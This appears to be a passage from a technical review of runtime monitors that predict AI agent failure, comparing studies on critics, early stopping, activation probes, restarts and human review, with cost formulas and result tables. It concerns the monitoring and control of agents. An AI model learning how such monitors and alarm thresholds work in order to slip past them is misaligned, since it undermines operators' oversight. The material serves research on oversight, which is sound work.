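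When bad runs are rare, a stricter alarm often does better, even though it catches fewer of them. If 1% of runs were bad, Kumar and colleagues' desktop alarm would raise about 8 false alarms per true alarm at its strictest setting and 25 at its loosest, based on the rates they measured on held-out runs.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The break-even rule assumes that a true alarm does some good. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Intervention Paradox* for alarms that trigger an attempt to put the agent back on course. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters as a critic, to predict from a partial run whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks held out from training.

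They then let the critic intervene whenever it put the probability of failure above 60%. An intervention either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. They tested each type with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for four versions in total. Each run could have up to 15 actions and three interventions. The tasks were 100 HotpotQA questions, 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, and 30 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

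| Benchmark and agent's model | Success without critic | Best version with critic | Worst version with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
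| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, no version beat the agent working alone, and the MiniMax agent lost more than 25 percentage points in every version. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail. The clearest gain there was 2.8 points for Qwen (p = 0.014), which is weak evidence because it is the best of twelve combinations on that benchmark.

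Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple balance. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or derail one that would have succeeded. If a share p of runs would fail, c is the share of those that the critic rescues, and d is the share of the others that it derails, success changes by

p · c − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d/(c + d). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, c was about 12% and d about 56%, so the critic could help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did. The team recommends such a pilot before any deployment, although with so few successes among 50 tasks, the estimate of d is rough.

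Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed. Undoing an early action often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. MiniMax recovered after 12% of interventions and GLM after 25%.

Better predictions would not have helped much. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotpotQA would have risen by just 4 to 8 points, with 11% to 18% of the failing runs succeeding instead. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

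The critic's predictions were also less useful than its AUROC suggests. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the success rate was 57% with no interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. The AUROC compares steps from runs on different tasks, so a critic can score well by identifying hard questions without identifying which action to undo.

This critic had no limit on false alarms over a whole run. Vasudev and colleagues tried raising its threshold to 90%, but success was still only 48%. An alarm with δ = 5% that intervenes once could derail at most 5% of good runs, which for Qwen on HotpotQA would lower success by at most 2.9 points. If it caught 28% of failures, as Kumar and colleagues' alarm did at that level, and rescued 18% of those, it would raise success by about 2.2 points. In the worst case, the net loss would be about 0.7 points.

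The study counts only solved tasks, but an alarm that stops an agent from deleting data is useful even if the agent never recovers.

### Ending runs to save computation

Ending a run also works without any recovery by the agent. The operator saves the remaining steps of failing runs, but pays for the monitor and loses the successful runs that the alarm stops. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, turn this into a condition. Let g be the share of the agent's cost that the alarm avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and k the share of successful runs that the alarm stops. The cost per solved task then changes by a factor of

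(1 − g + m) / (1 − k),

so it falls only if g > m + k.

Monitoring can easily cost more than it saves. Running the model GPT-5.6 Luna on 425 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost $28.44 without an alarm. Checking its progress with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost $33.20. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other monitor in the study, but it used 44.9% of the original budget to avoid spending 16.0%.

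StopLoss replaces the large judge with five small models, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on finished runs. Every three steps, each model gives a failure score to the agent's last three actions and their results, and StopLoss ends the run if the average score crosses a threshold. The five models cost only $0.44 on the Luna runs. The table also covers part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

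| Benchmark and agent's model | Change in cost per solved task | Failures caught | Successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 19.8% | 8.4% |

The threshold was meant to stop 5% of successful runs, but with Luna it stopped 1.0% on one benchmark and 27.8% on Pro, even though the monitor ranked runs about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that Pro's longer runs gave the score more chances to cross the threshold, and that successful runs there may also look riskier.

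Cost per solved task is a generous measure, because it values a lost success at only what an average success costs to produce. If a solved task is worth v times that cost, the condition becomes

g − m > v · k.

On Pro with Luna, the savings justify the losses only if v is below about 1.6. On Verified with Luna, the limit is 5.5, but a solved task cost only about 9 cents. The alarm saved about $1.55 there and lost three solved tasks, so it wasn't worth using for anyone who values a fixed bug at more than 52 cents. E-valuator's token savings on MATH had a similar weakness.

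Stopping runs earlier can reduce both the energy saved and the number of tasks solved. *AgentStop* (2026) reports cutting the energy that local agents waste on failed runs by more than 20%, with less than a 5% drop in tasks solved. Some more aggressive settings reduced the waste by less, because when the alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, the energy already used on that run is wasted too.

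### Reading failure from the agent's activations

The largest savings come from monitors that use the internal activations of the agent's model. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate after each of an agent's first six steps. At each gate, a probe uses the activations at the last word fragment of the agent's action to predict the chance of failure, and the run ends if that chance is above the gate's threshold.

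The limit on stopped successes applies to the whole run, and the limits on single gates don't determine the rate over the whole run. Ruan and colleagues therefore gave each gate six possible limits and tried all 46,656 combinations. They kept those that beat the whole-run target by at least 2 percentage points on a separate set of tasks, then chose the one with the largest savings. E-valuator's single threshold on the running maximum also controls stopped successes over the whole run, but separate gates can be set to stop runs less readily at step 1, when the signal may be weak, than at step 3.

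The tests used TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each agent. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved under three limits on how many successful runs could be stopped.

| Environment and agent's model | 10% limit | 5% limit | 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
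| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% |

The best single gate saved between 2.8% and 40.1% of tokens at the 10% limit. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at the 5% limit, a probe on the model's activations saved 41.6%, while a monitor that used only simple outward signals, such as error messages and word probabilities, saved 9.9%.

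In its best result, the method saves 45% of the tokens but loses 5% of the successes, which is worthwhile if a solved task is worth up to nine times what it costs. This is a better trade-off than any StopLoss result, but the agents are small models in simple environments. Ruan and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted tokens, so the savings in money and time are unknown.

The search for the best combination doesn't guarantee that the share of successes lost stays within the limit. On average, the share came within 2.4 points of the limit. To get a guarantee, the operator has to freeze the gates and test them on new successful runs. The formula used for E-valuator's threshold also gives the minimum number of these runs.

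### Hard tasks or bad attempts

Some of these monitors may mainly detect hard tasks, as E-valuator may have done on MATH. An operator could then skip such tasks before the agent starts, or give them to a stronger model. Abandoning one attempt for another is justified only if the monitor can distinguish a bad attempt from a good one at the same task.

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in 147,002 runs by coding agents, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. The runs covered four combinations of model and agent framework. In the largest collection, a simple model that saw the first 20,000 tokens ranked runs on different tasks with an AUROC of 0.61. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Even a small language model trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task did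 no better.

The usual measure, AUROC across tasks, can be misleading. Predicting each run's outcome from the success rate of other attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.97 across tasks, but within a task the AUROC is 0.50 by construction, because every attempt gets the same score.

By then, agents in the largest collection had already run a test in 88% of runs and edited code in 33%. A weak signal appeared later, with a within-task AUROC of 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of runs were still going at that point.

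The team also simulated restarts from the recorded runs, with a budget of 75,000 tokens per task. After 20,000 tokens, one rule stopped the half of the runs with the worst scores and used the remaining tokens for a new attempt at each stopped task.

| Framework and model | Tasks solved without restarts | Tasks solved with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
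| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

After a restart, the agent has to explore the code again and often runs out of tokens. Across 224 combinations of agent, token limit, threshold and restart rule, letting the first attempt continue was better in 216 and tied with restarting in seven. In the remaining one, restarting solved less than 0.01 percentage points more tasks, at a higher cost.

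These results are evidence against fresh restarts under a token limit, but a retry can keep some of the earlier work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, which lets a new attempt reuse the stopped run's edits. With one model, reusing edits raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while fresh restarts raised it to 66.8%.

They did not test probes on activations, so their results don't refute those of Ruan and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues' AUROC mixes different tasks, so the activations at step 1 may mainly show that a task is hard. If so, ending the run there still saves most of its cost, but a retry with the same model would probably fail too.

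### Ending benchmark runs early

Early stopping is easier to justify when nobody needs the agent's work, as in benchmark runs, which developers use to measure agents. One pass over SWE-bench Verified can cost more than $700. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ends a benchmark run as soon as its outcome seems clear and records the predicted result.

Shi and colleagues trained one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, then tested both on an agent whose runs were not in the training data. Both classifiers consist of decision trees that use features such as the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and the text of the run. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers also use a comparison of the agent's work with the known solution, but removing this comparison reduced the savings only from 26.0% of steps to 24.7%.

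The table shows the results for ranking agents. The method used only the failure classifier on TerminalBench and on Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, because the success classifier was unreliable on TerminalBench and hardly ever stopped a run on Toolathlon.

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Rank correlation with full runs | Agents with the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 0.991 | 81% |
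| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 24.6% | 0.959 | 59% |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar framework | 12.7% | 0.994 | 70% |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | 0.994 | 70% |

At these settings, between 89% and 97% of the predictions were right. An agent's measured success rate was off by one or two percentage points on average, partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. On SWE-bench Verified, about 1.2% of all runs were wrongly counted as successes and 0.5% as failures, which raised the average score by 0.8 points.

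The errors affect some agents more than others. The three best agents on SWE-bench Verified all scored slightly lower than in full runs, although the average agent scored higher. On TerminalBench, one of the best agents lost 4.6 points. The failure classifier can only lower scores, so agents that succeed more often can lose more points. A developer who wants to know whether a new prompt improves a strong agent by one point would still need full runs.

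### Trading speed against accuracy

An alarm that waits for more evidence is more often right but saves less. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, let the user choose this balance with a single number. Their rule for when to stop, α-STOP, is named after that number, which has nothing to do with the target risk α, so it appears here as w. The rule tries to maximise the average of

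w · (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − w) · (cost of delay).

The rule waits for strong evidence when w is near 1 and acts early when w is small. Its input includes w, an estimate of the chance of failure, the strongest signs of failure so far and a numerical summary of the conversation. The rule first learns to imitate a simple threshold and then improves by trial and error. One α-STOP model covers every balance, whereas earlier learned rules had to be retrained for each one.

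Failing runs often give little warning. Three language models read complete failed runs and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. They gave high ratings to only 5% to 11% of turns, and the first highly rated turn came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through the run. The ratings reflect what looks relevant in hindsight, so weaker signs may appear earlier.

Baidya and colleagues scored each method by the area that its combinations of accuracy and speed cover, so a larger area is better. The table compares α-STOP with a simple threshold on the same failure estimate.

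| Dataset | α-STOP | Simple threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.734 | 0.694 |
| Appointment booking | 0.584 | 0.511 |
| Persuasion | 0.757 | 0.675 |
| AppWorld (agents using apps) | 0.744 | 0.712 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.896 | 0.887 |

The gains are smaller on the two agent datasets than on the conversations. An operator can adjust either a simple threshold or an alarm based on M_t without retraining, and the M_t alarm only requires changing 1/δ.

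α-STOP offers no bound on false alarms, and w doesn't control how a false alarm weighs against a missed failure. The training objective treats the two errors as equally costly. An operator who considers a deleted database a thousand times worse than an unnecessary stop can't express this by changing w.

### What each intervention costs

The break-even rule changes if every alarm has a cost H, whether it is right or wrong. H could be the time a person spends on a review or the work of cleaning up after a stopped run. With the alarm from the beginning of this section, the harm avoided per true alarm must exceed

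0.75 L + 1.75 H if 10% of runs are bad, and 8.25 L + 9.25 H if 1% are bad.

The operator can reduce both L and H by choosing the right intervention.

| Intervention | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the run | The finished task, plus cleanup | Can leave work half done |
| Asking a human | Review time and a delay | Reviewers may dismiss true alarms |
| Retrying | Repeated work and possible failure | May repeat the same mistake |
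| Blocking one action | One action, if the agent recovers | Has to come before the action |

*Ending the run* is easy for a maths problem, where the operator can throw away the unfinished work. But if an agent has sent 30 of 50 invoices or moved half of a customer database, somebody has to find out what it did and either finish the job or reverse it, even if the alarm was right. The benchmark results above don't include this extra work, because they count only tokens, money, energy and solved tasks. An operator can reduce it by having the agent work on a copy, or by delaying the stop until the data are consistent. Delaying the stop doesn't affect the false-alarm bound, but it gives a bad run more time to do harm.

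*Asking a human* makes L small, since a good run can continue after the review. If each review takes ten minutes and 1% of runs are bad, reviewing the 56 alarms in 1,000 runs takes just over nine hours and uncovers six bad runs, or about an hour and a half for each. That time is well spent if a bad run could destroy a company's data, but not if it would only produce a wrong answer. Reviewers who see eight false alarms for every true one may also stop taking them seriously. And if the system intervenes in 86% of runs, as ToolChain-CRC did on its harder tasks, people end up doing most of the work. Baidya and colleagues mention handing over to a human as a possible response to an alert, but they evaluate only the alerts.

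*Retrying* makes sense if a second attempt has a good chance of success and repeating the steps is safe. For example, an agent that has already paid a supplier must not pay again. Given the results on restarts, the new attempt should keep useful edits and test results. If the task is too hard for the model, switching to a stronger model is better than retrying with the same one.

*Blocking one action* suits harms caused by a single irreversible step. The blocked action leaves nothing to clean up, and the rest of the run can continue. But the experiments with the critic suggest that even undoing one action can derail an agent, so a blocked agent may need a human or a clear explanation of what it is allowed to do instead. For the most dangerous actions, the operator may prefer to require evidence of safety beforehand rather than wait for an alarm.

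### Where the studies disagree

Ruan and colleagues think failure is predictable enough early in a run to save a lot of computation, but Srinivasan and colleagues find almost nothing in an agent's early behaviour that separates a bad attempt from a good one. Existing data could help resolve this disagreement, because Ruan and colleagues ran each TextCraft task eight times and each WebShop task four times. Comparing the probe's scores only between successful and failed attempts at the same task would show whether activations contain information about failure beyond the task's difficulty. Repeating this test on large coding agents would show whether the result holds for longer tasks.

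Researchers also disagree about how much improving prediction can achieve. Liang and colleagues want cheaper monitors whose thresholds carry over to new agents and tasks, while Vasudev and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is how agents respond to correction. Both can be right, because ending a run saves money however the agent would respond to correction.

A randomised experiment could test the interventions directly. Experimenters would run each task several times with an alarm at a fixed δ. Each time it sounded, they would randomly choose whether to let the run continue, end it, call a human, retry with the earlier work, or block the next action. The runs that continued would show what the other runs lost through intervention. Comparing the alarm with one that fired at random, equally often and at similar steps, would show how much its timing mattered. Comparing it with a prediction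 made before the first step would show how much of its effect came from task difficulty alone.

The experimenters would have to record the total cost, including reviews and cleanup, as well as solved tasks and harm. Suppose 10% of runs are bad, so about 43% of the runs that set off the alarm would succeed if left alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting an intervention that raises this to 48%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,550 alarms for each of the two choices. At 105 alarms per 1,000 runs, that takes about 30,000 runs in total. This is feasible for short software tasks, since Srinivasan and colleagues analysed almost five times as many. Serious harm is too rare in real runs for such a test, so the experimenters would have to plant hazards in a sandbox and count how often each intervention came before the damage.
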